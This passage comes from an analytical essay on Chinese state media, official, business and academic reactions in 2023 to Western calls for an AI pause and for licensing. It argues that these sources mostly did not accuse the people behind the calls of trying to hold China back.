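The *Global Times* also covered Altman's appearance before the US Senate in May. For *环球时报专访AI业内人士*, Zhang Ni and Yang Shasha interviewed three people in the AI industry about the strengths and weaknesses of China and the United States. In their introduction, they called Altman's request for regulation unexpected and quoted his warning that a great deal could go wrong with the technology. They then asked whether AI should be developed at all and how China should prepare.

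About a month later the newspaper began a series on AI and its history. Fan and Li opened *AI七十年,从一篇论文到一个世界* ("Seventy years of AI, from one paper to a whole world") with a T-shirt that President Biden had given to the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. It read "The future is AI", where "AI" also stood for America and India. In the same paragraph the reporters noted that many entrepreneurs and scholars feared AI could cause human extinction, and promised to explain how the technology would affect geopolitics. They mentioned great-power rivalry and the extinction warnings together but did not claim that one explained the other.

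The newspaper mentioned the extinction statement again in its review of the year on 28 December. In *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪!人工智能大模型火爆全年的背后* (the title calls ChatGPT "the first shot" in the boom in large models), Zhao and Liu (2023) listed the statement among the reasons for concern about AI, but wrongly named Musk as its leading signatory. He had signed the pause letter, not this statement. They also misquoted the statement as saying that AI could cause human extinction and was as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war. The original says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside those other dangers.

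Both mistakes made the warning more striking, and the reporters did not try to discredit it. They then covered the November AI safety summit in Britain, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration. They ended with Yu Siyuan, an internet analyst who wanted countries to work together on trustworthy AI.

| Date in 2023 | Article | Author and language | Treatment of the call | Kind of response |
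|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | CGTN | Unsigned, based on Reuters; English | Reports Western critics of the pause letter | Objection on other grounds, relayed |
| 3 April | China Daily | Unsigned opinion; English | Endorses a pause | Support |
| 8 April | Cao, *Global Times* | Staff reporter; Chinese | Quotes Chinese and foreign voices for and against | Support and objection on other grounds |
| 13 April | Gong, *Science and Technology Daily* | Signed column; English | Endorses the spirit of the pause letter | Support |
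| 12 May | Shen, *Wenhui Daily* | Staff reporter; Chinese | Interviews a signatory and explains the warnings | Mostly sympathetic reporting |
| 28 December | Zhao and Liu, *Global Times* | Staff reporters; Chinese | Reports the extinction statement | Neutral reporting |

### The search for an accusation

Six articles are a small sample, and an accusation could have appeared elsewhere. A web search for 2023 texts in the *Global Times*, the *PLA Daily* (the army's newspaper) and Guancha (a nationalist commentary site in Shanghai) found no accusation that calls for a pause were meant to hold China back. The search terms were words a Chinese accuser would probably use: 遏制 (contain), 阴谋 (plot) and 缓兵之计 (stalling tactic). But the search index held few Chinese pages, and the search did not specifically target the Xinhua news agency or the *People's Daily*.

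If half of all state-media articles about the warnings had accused the people behind them of trying to hold China back, six articles picked at random would all lack the accusation less than 2% of the time. If one in five had made it, that chance would be about 26%. The six articles are therefore strong evidence that suspicion was not the standard line in the state press, but they can't rule out that a sizeable minority of articles expressed it. They also weren't a random sample, since well-known English-language articles are easier to find than Chinese ones.

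The closest statement from that spring came from scholars and was about weapons. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Zhu and Su (2023) discussed efforts to write international rules for military AI. They argued that the United States, European countries and other developed states treated "soft rules", meaning norms without legal force, as a tool for building their own advantage. One of them was a specialist at the centre, and the other was a civil engineering undergraduate at another university.

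That accusation about the motives behind AI rules came in the same year as the pause letter, but it concerned killer robots and the conduct of governments, so it does not count as suspicion of calls to pause AI. It does show that Chinese security scholars had the argument available and could easily have applied it to the letter.

The same Tsinghua centre, which studies strategic rivalry, wrote about the letter on 7 April without doing so. *专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023) ("Experts call for a pause in AI development"), part of a series on English vocabulary in the news, translated terms such as "moratorium" and "pump the brakes" with examples from Western media. In a short, neutral introduction, the centre predicted that the signatories would struggle to persuade the rest of the technology world and that governments were unlikely to act quickly.

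When Chinese writers use the language of containment, they are often describing trade restrictions. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes a "campaign to hem in" Chinese high-technology industries that began under the first Trump administration. Its main example is the American trade blacklist that included the telecoms company Huawei.

An openly suspicious Chinese text about a call for a pause did appear in 2026. On 4 June that year, three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic published a report calling on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers asked whether safety was the company's only motive. They pointed to the share sale and to Anthropic's work for American intelligence agencies,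 and warned that a pause led by companies could become a tool of geopolitical competition. Much of their case came from American critics of Anthropic, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

Three years after the 2023 pause letter, the Fudan researchers also cited it as evidence against Anthropic. They observed that Amodei had not signed it, which made his later enthusiasm look convenient. Although they were looking for hidden motives, they did not question those of the people who wrote or signed the letter.

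### What a newspaper column can show

A column in a Chinese newspaper usually shows only that the authorities were willing to let the view appear, although foreigners often take it as a message from the leadership because the party supervises the press. China Daily's editorial shows that support for a pause was acceptable in a party newspaper in April 2023, but not that any senior official wanted one. Gong's column is even weaker evidence of official views because it was published under an individual's name.

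China Daily asked for a suspension, but China's government did not order its laboratories to pause. The regulator's draft rules let companies keep training models.

The absence of accusations is harder to interpret than the endorsements. Perhaps few editors suspected anything, or perhaps they did but saw no use in printing their suspicions while Beijing was writing its own AI rules and wanted to look responsible. Complaints about "hegemony" were common in the state press, so a ban on accusing Americans of bad faith can't explain the absence.

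We can therefore learn something from the silence about what the state wanted the public to hear, but much less about what officials said to one another. Wasil and Durgin (2024) note in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* that their own collection of Chinese and American statements gives no insight into private discussions between policymakers. They also looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, using Chinese search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". A Chinese official who dismissed the warnings as a plot would not have qualified for their list, so it can't show how common such officials were.

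### The government's own statements

Statements by diplomats are better evidence of policy than newspaper columns, because diplomats speak for the state. In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, warned about AI and complained about the United States. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* summarizes his speech. Concordia, a Beijing organization that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, had an interest in finding encouraging remarks, but it also reported the complaint.

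In the warning, Zhang called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld". He asked for systems to detect and respond to risks, better testing of AI, and guarantees of human control, so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He also worried that terrorists or extremists might misuse AI. These concerns overlap with those in the pause letter, but Zhang was not endorsing a pause. He wanted people to be able to switch off a system that was going wrong, whereas the letter asked laboratories not to train stronger systems.

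Zhang complained that a "certain developed country" sought "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructed the technological development of others. Concordia calls this a common Chinese government criticism of the United States. Zhang's complaint closely resembles the Foreign Ministry's complaint about the chip controls in October 2022.

Nothing in Concordia's account suggests that Zhang accused the United States of using warnings about AI to obstruct other countries. He was giving such a warning himself, so it would have been strange for him to call it an American trick. His remark belongs with the complaints about US technology policy. A listener who already distrusted the warnings could still have connected the two halves of the speech and inferred that motive on their own.

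The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, makes a similar complaint. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and coercive measures that obstruct other countries' development of AI, but it does not link these barriers to warnings about AI risk.

In the passages of the initiative that Wasil and Durgin quote, the government supports safety measures, including a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and UN discussions about an international body to govern AI. It also wants countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology open source. These requests suggest that Beijing mainly feared being excluded from the technology and from making its rules. That fear could turn into suspicion of a pause run by American companies, but in 2023 the government was asking to be included.

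In November 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the British AI summit. The declaration warns of "substantial risks" from the most advanced AI, including misuse and problems in making systems do what humans intend. China's government would probably have refused to sign if it had publicly regarded such warnings as a Western ploy.

China's official concern in 2023 was about as weak a signal as the extinction statement, because it required Beijing to give up little. The declaration was not binding, and Zhang could speak about human control without restricting any Chinese company. Meanwhile, the rules that did bind companies were getting looser. Concordia AI noted that the final rules on generative AI, published the same month as Zhang's speech, dropped the three-month deadline for retraining a model that produced banned content.

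The Chinese word 安全 is also ambiguous. It means both "safety" and "security", and officials often use it when discussing threats to the state. A Chinese government committee combined the two meanings in a technical standard it issued in 2024. According to Wasil and Durgin, the committee told companies to be careful with models that might deceive humans or copy themselves, and to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. A Chinese official who called for "safe" AI in 2023 might therefore have been worried about losing control of AI, forbidden political opinions, or both.

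### Xi Jinping's remarks in 2026

China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke more directly about the danger three years later, in his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin identified the speech as Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. That January, he had raised the same danger for future technologies in general at a study session for the party's top leaders.

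Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks. Arcesati thought this might mean he was worried about design flaws in AI models as well as how people used them. She was cautious, because "controllability" has long been a favourite word in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested to her that the leadership was thinking broadly about preserving human judgment and power. Western debates about AI safety focus more on superintelligent machines that threaten human survival.

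Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, noted that Xi had asked for new AI laws, technical systems for monitoring risks and emergency plans. She predicted more testing before companies release their models. Xi also reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, whose models are harder to recall once released.

Two months after Xi warned about loss of control, his Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's essay with a warning against fearmongering. Chinese officials can therefore be concerned about AI and also suspicious of Americans. An official who took the risk seriously in 2023 could likewise have distrusted the people warning about it. We can't infer from Xi's speech what he himself thought of the pause letter that year.

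Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, linked the change since 2023 to the progress of Chinese models. When Chinese models lagged behind, she wrote, decision makers in China treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority problem and thought it was enough to regulate what companies did with them. As Chinese models approached the best American ones, the leadership had more reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic and whether action would follow.

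Her account resembles the history of the test ban, in which China became friendlier to limits once it had caught up. But in the 1960s China loudly attacked the treaty while it was still behind, and there is no sign that it did the same to the AI warnings. Zhang's speech at the UN shows that at least some officials were already talking about human control in 2023. If Lu is right about the other officials, many of them may not have taken the danger seriously enough to wonder about the motives of those calling for a pause.

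## What Chinese companies and the business press said

Several Chinese technology executives rejected a pause on 30 March 2023, the day after most people first saw the pause letter. Their companies were hurrying to build rivals to ChatGPT, so they had a more direct stake in the matter than any newspaper or ministry. In press reports of their remarks, none of them calls the letter a foreign trick, although doing so might have won them sympathy in Beijing.

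### The executives' replies

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, gave the fullest response, in a post on the social network Weibo. According to China Daily, he wrote that not developing technology like GPT-4 was the greatest insecurity. He expected it to start an industrial revolution bigger than the internet and make countries more productive and competitive, so China had to keep up. Because Chinese companies were still about two years behind GPT-4, he said, it was "too early to worry about the risks".

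Zhou's conclusion follows only if the danger to China comes from Chinese models. The letter's signatories feared systems that nobody could control, and such an American system could harm people in China however weak the Chinese ones were. Zhou wrote that the evolution of AI no longer depended on what any individual wanted, according to the *Global Times* article *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). This partly answers the objection, because a country gains little safety by staying behind if nobody can stop the technology.

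Zhou's most relevant remark about motive appears in Jiang, *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, a South China Morning Post report. He did not think a moratorium would hinder China from developing its own large language models, because China was "in all honesty two years away" from GPT-4, and he understood that the letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than that. Someone could hold this view and still believe the letter was meant to hold China back, but Zhou gave no hint of believing so.

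Zhou also took part of the warning seriously. He predicted that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might become a new species, and he admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would bring. The prediction is hard to reconcile with his advice not to worry yet, and it may have been showmanship, since he also promised that people working with AI would become "Homo sapiens 2.0". But he probably wasn't trying to expose the letter as a pretext, since he repeated its most frightening idea in a stronger form.

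Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, wrote that Zhou had "dismissed concerns". Both Liu and the *Global Times* left out the prediction about consciousness in his post. Anyone relying on these English reports would think Zhou more contemptuous of the warning than he was.

Two other executives spoke that Thursday at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference for politicians and business leaders. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the AI company iFlytek, said that she and her colleagues did not want to see GPT-4 technology stop or slow down. "Once tech advances, there is no way to stop or reverse it," she said. She called the technology a double-edged sword and asked for more work on safe and controllable AI. Her objection was that a pause was impossible, and she did not mention China's position or the signatories' aims.

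Shen Dou, executive vice-president of Baidu, told Chinese companies to act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much, and to work out how AI could strengthen what they already did well. He predicted that more than half of all people would one day work as "instructors", guiding AI through its tasks. China Daily presented this as part of the industry's reply to the letter, but Shen's quoted words show little beyond impatience. They don't mention a pause, and he could have given the same advice before the letter appeared.

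Of the people the newspaper quoted, only Du explicitly opposed a pause, so its opening claim that "leading Chinese tech companies" opposed one goes further than its quotations support. The newspaper also quoted Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, who told people to embrace the technology even if it meant fewer jobs, because they would have more chances to enjoy life.

Reactions in Chinese technology circles were mixed. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity news site, summarized and reprinted the letter. The site's writer concluded that if even the makers of AI could not fully understand or control their systems, the race might really be "out of control" (失控). A few start-up founders signed the letter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

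A week after the letter, the Indian news site Firstpost did publish an explicit accusation of motive, but it was aimed at Musk and China. In the headline of *Halting AI*, Das (2023) claimed that the two shared "an ulterior motive" in calling for a pause, and the article pointed to the Chinese scientists who had backed Musk. This suspicion fits the letter's terms slightly better than the suspicion that the pause was meant to hold China back, because a halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have given Chinese companies time to catch up.

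### EqualOcean's two articles

EqualOcean, a Chinese business research company that publishes in English, carried two articles on the letter on 18 April, both by Yunfeng Zhang. The headline of one, *Elon Musk Says Pause in AI Development to Be Safer?* (Zhang, 2023), continues with the answer "That's Not True", so a reader skimming the headlines would expect an attack on Musk's honesty.

The article doesn't contain one. Zhang reported the view that a pause was unnecessary because the industry had known for years how to develop AI responsibly. Oded Netzer of Columbia Business School, for example, suggested building human expectations into a system from the start and checking it regularly. Zhang criticized Microsoft, Google and Meta for cutting AI ethics staff, writing that the cuts saved money in the short term but might be bad for the technology in the long run, because ethicists are employed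 partly to slow new products down until someone has reviewed them.

Zhang thus disputed the need for a pause but approved of delay by other means. The interests in question belonged to three American companies that were saving on salaries. Google was also among the companies a pause would have restrained, as was OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, so distrust of them is, if anything, a reason to support the letter.

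Zhang gave a fuller opinion in the other article, *What Should We Really Worry About Facing Large AI Models?* (Zhang, 2023), arguing that the industry would never agree to stop for six months, but that it was putting speed ahead of safety and society needed it to slow down a little. Zhang also said the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Zhang argued that language models are networks that produce probable text and cannot become self-aware, so the danger comes from the people and companies that use them. The dangers Zhang listed were the concentration of power in a few large companies, damage to public information, surveillance, copyright problems and wasted energy.

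Someone collecting Chinese accusations could easily misread Zhang's sentence "They want to make as much money as possible". Zhang added that "they" cared little about democracy or the environment, but the article never makes clear who "they" are. The surrounding sentences are about those who deploy AI, and Zhang complained that alarmists make listeners forget that people decide to deploy it, so "they" are most likely the companies selling AI. Even if Zhang meant the letter's signatories, Zhang would be accusing them of greed, not of wanting to hold China back.

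Zhang also praised OpenAI, the company with the most to gain from an American lead, for releasing weaker versions first and learning from them. Zhang called this "the right approach" but wanted laboratories to disclose their training data and model designs. The article ends with doubt about whether Microsoft, Google and OpenAI would live up to what they said about ethics.

Both articles criticize the letter for reasons other than rivalry, though the longer one also partly supports it. They are weak evidence of what Chinese business people thought, because Zhang wrote in English and relied mostly on the views of Americans and Europeans.

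### Licences and the moat

Altman's proposal for licences was easier for suspicious readers to attack than the pause letter. In the United States, Techdirt accused him of seeking protection from competitors in an article titled *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, "moat" being business jargon for a barrier that keeps competitors out. According to the article, people once thought only Google, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft had the data and computing power to lead in AI, until newcomers proved them wrong. On this view, licences would restore by law a barrier that newcomers had begun to overcome.

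Chinese business writers also use the metaphor of a moat (护城河), and they could have applied it to Altman in two ways. They could have accused him of a plan against China, in which licences would protect American companies from Chinese ones. Or they could have accused him of seeking a monopoly to protect his own lead, in which case licences would shut out every smaller rival, including American start-ups, and China would be only one of many victims.

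Web searches found no Chinese text from 2023 that made either claim. But they returned few pages in Chinese, so the moat argument may well have circulated on Chinese business sites.

The coverage found is mild. Reporting from New York for China Daily, Ai (2023) covered Altman's testimony in *ChatGPT chief urges strict regulations on AI* and noted that senators treated him far more gently than they had the heads of Facebook and TikTok. In Taiwan, Hsiao's *OpenAI proposed license to regulate AI, Baidu urges self content moderation* presented the American proposal alongside Baidu's call for companies to moderate content themselves.

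Zhang Ni and Yang Shasha interviewed three industry figures for the Chinese edition of the *Global Times*. The reporters introduced the interviews with Altman's request for regulation, which gave the three a good opportunity to question his motives. One of them, Zhou Hongyi, said that if GPT-4 scored 100, many Chinese models would score 60 or 70, and that talk of China overtaking America might be an empty slogan for now. But he saw no insurmountable technical obstacle. Although OpenAI had not disclosed its training data or methods, he said, the framework for training large models was open source and the technical direction was clear.

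Zhou said that market leaders usually keep their code closed and that competitors break the monopoly by publishing theirs. He mentioned Google and Meta, which had both recently released language models. He saw monopoly as an ordinary feature of business, and American companies as among those undermining it.

Bi Qi, chief expert at the state-owned operator China Telecom, said in an interview that there was no need yet to consider a pause. He argued that ChatGPT could not compete with people because it reasoned far worse than they did and had no drive of its own. A system that could teach and motivate itself might be a nightmare, he said, but it was a long way off. Later in the interview he said that an American embargo on hardware would cause China some difficulty, though less than its shortage of top experts and refined algorithms. He did not connect the embargo to a pause.

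The third interviewee, Ding Lei, who had built a data science platform at PayPal, praised Altman's grasp of both technology and business and hoped that China would produce an Altman of its own.

None of the three discussed licences, perhaps because an American licence would not by itself bind a Chinese company. Official permission was also a familiar idea in China. In August 2023, a group of experts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law to inform the government's drafting. As Concordia AI describes it, developers would need government permits to research, build or offer AI products for a list of risky uses, and applicants would have to show that they had safeguards against losing control. The experts proposed this system, which is close to Altman's licences, three months after his testimony, so they probably did not see licensing as inherently a way to hold China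 back.

On 10 June, Altman addressed the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. He called for global cooperation with China to reduce the risks of AI, and for Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Less than four weeks earlier, he had told the Senate that America had to continue to lead. No Chinese criticism of the talk turned up, though a hostile commentator could have pointed to the contrast with his Senate remarks.

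This absence is weak evidence, because Concordia AI co-hosted the forum where Altman spoke and had little reason to collect complaints about him. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) also mentions the talk, but draws heavily on Concordia. Concordia notes that Western media covered the talk widely, but that does not show what Chinese listeners thought of it.

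### Kai-Fu Lee on closed systems

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who founded the AI company 01.AI in 2023, expressed the fear of monopoly most clearly. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Open-Source Models to Reach Its Potential*, a Wall Street Journal column that he also posted in Chinese, Lee told the story of Johannes Gutenberg, who tried to keep his printing press secret until a former investor copied it and hired away his best technician. He asked readers to imagine that one company had controlled the printing press, or that it had stayed within one nation.

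Lee complained that OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. The leading systems were trained mostly on American and English-language data, so they worked badly in less common languages and reflected American values that might offend people or even break the law elsewhere. He thought every country should have a good model suited to its own culture.

This comes close to a national grievance, but Lee rejected that interpretation. He wrote that the key competition "isn't China vs. the U.S." but between open and closed systems. The sentence appears in both languages, so he wasn't saying it only to please American readers. He did not mention the pause letter or licences, so the column can't count as an objection to either.

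Lee was also promoting his own company, which had just released a model that anyone could use and modify. This openness distinguished 01.AI from OpenAI. But his principle allowed an exception that suited his business, since he planned to keep 01.AI's larger models closed and thought the technology giants could do the same.

By late November, Lee had moved closer to the views of the people issuing the warnings. As recently as 2018, TIME reports, he had written that AI able to match people at most mental work was still decades away. Now, after years of concentrating on social problems such as deepfakes and bias, he proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety, according to Sixth Tone. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who had become an institute director at Tsinghua University, suggested devoting 10% of capital to safety.

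Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search company Sogou, started building large models in the same months. TMTPost's *Besieging ChatGPT* lists him among the prominent figures who had done so, along with Lee and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. No statement by Wang Xiaochuan about the pause letter or licences turned up.

The argument that restraint protects the leading company appeared in a Chinese publication in 2026, when the Fudan University researchers examined Anthropic's call for a pause. They reported analysts' view that a pause would raise barriers to new companies and prolong Anthropic's advantage, and noted that Anthropic released two new models five days after the appeal. Because this call came from a leading AI company, it was far more open to that argument than a letter from a non-profit.

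### Robin Li's warning

Robin Li, the head of Baidu, sounded quite different in May 2023 from his deputy in March. He spoke on 26 May at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, ten days after Altman's testimony and four days before the extinction statement. He talked mostly about the benefits of large models, but he also said that people must prevent a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public reference to this danger by the chief executive of a major Chinese technology company.

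Li called on countries with advanced AI to cooperate and write rules together, in the spirit of Xi Jinping's slogan of a "community of common destiny". But he also said a country had to get to the "cards table" first if it wanted "discourse power", a Chinese political term for influence over how others discuss and decide things.

The image of the card table suggests that Li expected the rules to favour whoever helped to write them. That view gives a reason to resist a pause, because a country without strong models may have no say in the rules. It could also lead to the suspicion that those already writing the rules want to keep others out. Li did not voice that suspicion in the speech as Concordia summarizes it. He took the danger to be real and concluded that China should help manage it.

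Li was not gloomy about AI in general. Pandaily's *Baidu’s Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* quotes him on 18 May as saying he was not worried that large models would reduce job opportunities. He could consistently be relaxed about jobs and uneasy about control, but the two speeches suggest that the warning was a small part of what he wanted to say that month. The warning also required nothing of Baidu, and Concordia mentions no offer from Li to slow the company's own work.

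### What the companies stood to gain

The executives who opposed a pause had products to sell. Baidu had presented Ernie Bot two weeks before Shen spoke at Boao, iFlytek was developing a similar model, and 360 had already shown some of its own work. The research firm IDC expected AI spending in China to reach $14.75 billion that year, about a tenth of the world total. Lee's investment firm, Sinovation Ventures, managed $3 billion in Chinese technology assets, according to TIME.

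People in that position will say that AI development must continue whether they think the letter is honest, foolish or devious, so their opposition is almost no evidence of what they thought of the signatories.

Zhou's interests were more mixed, because he also sold cybersecurity. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2023, he called for new cybersecurity technology and more security services and products, according to a news report reproduced by Tsinghua University (2023). He could profit both from the spread of AI and from anxiety about it, which may help explain why he predicted conscious machines and told people not to worry in the same post.

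An accusation would have served the same interests. In his May interview Zhou asked for more support, understanding and tolerance for companies building large models, while the internet regulator was finishing its rules on generative AI. He could have strengthened his case by telling officials that the Americans wanted to hold China back. He didn't say this even to a nationalist newspaper, so his silence is somewhat more informative than that of someone with nothing to gain.

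Companies may also have had reasons to keep such thoughts to themselves. Some depended on American chips or hoped for foreign investment, and a public quarrel would not have helped them get either. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, suggested to Sixth Tone that people in the industry may worry that talking about safety will reveal what their systems can do.

Zhou did not complain about the chip controls that spring. In May he thought China was unlikely to get stuck for lack of foreign technology. He put more weight on hardware only later, telling Yicai in *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path* (2024) that Chinese companies lagged mainly in computing power because of limits on chip technology. Most of his 2023 remarks appeared in state newspapers, whose editors would have had little reason to cut a complaint about Washington.

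## What Chinese scientists and scholars said

Several Chinese researchers signed the pause letter, so they probably did not see it as a trick against their own country. Other Chinese academics thought a pause was unnecessary, and some who study international relations resented American power over AI. Searches found no text from 2023 in which any of them accused the people behind the three calls of trying to slow China down.

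### The signatories' reasons

Zeng Yi, who runs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Shen of the *Wenhui Daily* in May 2023 why he had signed the call for a pause. Generative AI was moving so fast, he said, that a potential danger could become a real one within weeks. Companies were all working on large models, but few talked about guarding against the risks. He thought people had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that a six-month pause was necessary to deal with some of the dangers first.

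He did not think six months would be enough, but he called the pause a suggestion worth trying and said some preparation would be far better than none. He did not mention the race between China and the United States in the interview.

Zeng also did not believe ChatGPT was close to human intelligence. He told Shen that large models only seemed intelligent. Because they had no concept of "I", they could not put themselves in another person's place or really understand emotions. He worried that the models would make it hard for people to trust what they saw and heard, and that people would let them make decisions for which no machine could take responsibility.

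Zeng went further in other statements that year. He signed the extinction statement, as did other leading Chinese academics and industry figures, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). He also told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) any practical reason to protect humans. The *Global Times* published his remarks on 19 July, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that wants governments to cooperate on the danger.

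Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and former president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the pause letter. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that he had been thinking about the dangers of advanced AI for years before the letter. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented machines from matching or surpassing the human brain, and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on managing the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

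By mid-2025, Huang was putting more weight on defence. An interviewer asked him whether making AI more capable and making it safer were contradictory aims. The Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, combines the characters for spear and shield, and Huang replied that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it might be too sharp. He gave no sign of regretting his signature. Logogram observes that a six-month pause may not make AI less capable but would certainly interrupt work on making it more capable.

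In the same interview, Huang claimed the pause letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible, because OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime. But if Huang meant it, he believed the letter had slowed an American company.

The South China Morning Post interviewed other signatories from the mainland and Hong Kong, whose reasons varied. One of them, Cai, thought there were only a couple of years before AI grew beyond human imagination, and suggested using the time to "coach it to be good" in the metaverse, a shared virtual world. Zhang disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models. Zhao, of the company Tricorder, objected to people using ChatGPT to grade research papers, because this meant letting AI judge human work. Chen Yongli, founder of Edgenesis,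 a start-up working on internet-connected devices, thought people should take ChatGPT's power seriously.

Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, said the university would ask students to pause their use of ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out how they should use the tool. "We're not banning this forever," he said.

These people had different reasons for worrying about AI, and some worried more about homework or jobs than about extinction. None of the reasons they gave the newspaper concerned the balance of power between China and America. They were also not typical of Chinese opinion, which Zeng's own survey, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), found to be divided.

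### Academics who saw no urgent danger

In early April 2023, the *National Business Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper, asked several academics about the pause letter. They said that GPT-4 merely did what people told it to do and was nowhere near self-awareness, which they considered the threshold that mattered. One compared human-level intelligence to the speed of light, a limit that no computer could pass.

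These objections differ in that they concern what the technology can do. A fairly simple reply is that a system does not need to be aware of itself to spread falsehoods or put people out of work, both dangers that the pause letter raised. Zeng agreed with the academics that large models had no sense of self, but he signed the letter anyway.

Zhang Bo, who founded one of China's first AI research groups at Tsinghua University in 1978, had made the reply more strongly in 2022. Logogram quotes him as saying that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that engineers could not reliably explain or steer neural networks. Zhang is chief scientist at the safety company RealAI, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem.

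Liang Zheng, the Tsinghua governance scholar, gave a different reason for calm. He told Shen that regulators usually face the "Collingridge dilemma", in which they can't foresee a technology's effects before it arrives, and afterwards it is often too late or too expensive to act. He thought humanity had escaped this dilemma many times by adapting its rules. For example, carmakers fitted brakes before they sold cars in large numbers, and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later.

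Liang admitted that AI was moving unusually fast, but he thought the response had been reasonably prompt. China's regulator had published its draft rules less than five months after ChatGPT's release. He had also told the *Global Times* in April that the letter's warning was necessary, which is consistent with thinking that ordinary regulation will be enough.

Zeng and Liang mainly disagreed about timing, and neither's argument depended on who wrote the letter. Liang expected governments to fix AI's faults as they appeared, as they had with cars, but Zeng thought companies were releasing systems before anyone knew how to fix the faults.

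Some senior Chinese scientists have remained sceptical of large models. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complaining that people exaggerate isolated successes. It also quotes Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed programme to develop general AI, calling the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance".

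In an interview summarized in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu argued that China should explore other routes to AI, such as modelling human thought, instead of copying the American focus on models that need enormous amounts of data and computing power. He called the race "a struggle to control the narrative", which could pass for an accusation but was part of his case against following the American approach. He takes the safety problem seriously enough to have co-written a long survey of alignment research in October 2023.

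### Suspicion among scholars of international relations

Academics who study rivalry between states were the most likely to suspect that the warnings were meant to contain China. In their Tsinghua report, Zhu and Su accused developed countries of using non-binding rules on military AI to gain an advantage, which was probably the closest these academics came to making that charge in 2023.

After ChatGPT's release, Huang Rihan, a journalism professor, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, wrote an article on AI and national security. According to Arcesati and Creemers in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Huang and Yao argued that leadership in AI had become a tool for the United States to maintain its hegemony. Huang and Yao expected generative AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots", and Western countries to use it to manipulate public opinion. In response, they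 wanted China to set up regional organizations that would share training data and technology with other countries.

According to Arcesati and Creemers, Huang and Yao complained about American power and did not discuss warnings about AI risk. Their argument also gives little reason to suspect the pause letter, because the pause would have halted the leading American laboratories first. Arcesati links the spread of such pessimism in China to American restrictions on advanced chips.

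More than two years after the pause letter, a Chinese scholar connected warnings about AI with national advantage. In the China Daily column *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asked why talk of a threat to human survival had failed to unite countries, and answered that defining the risk had become "a new arena for international competition". Dong argued that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" drew attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems, and so presented American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

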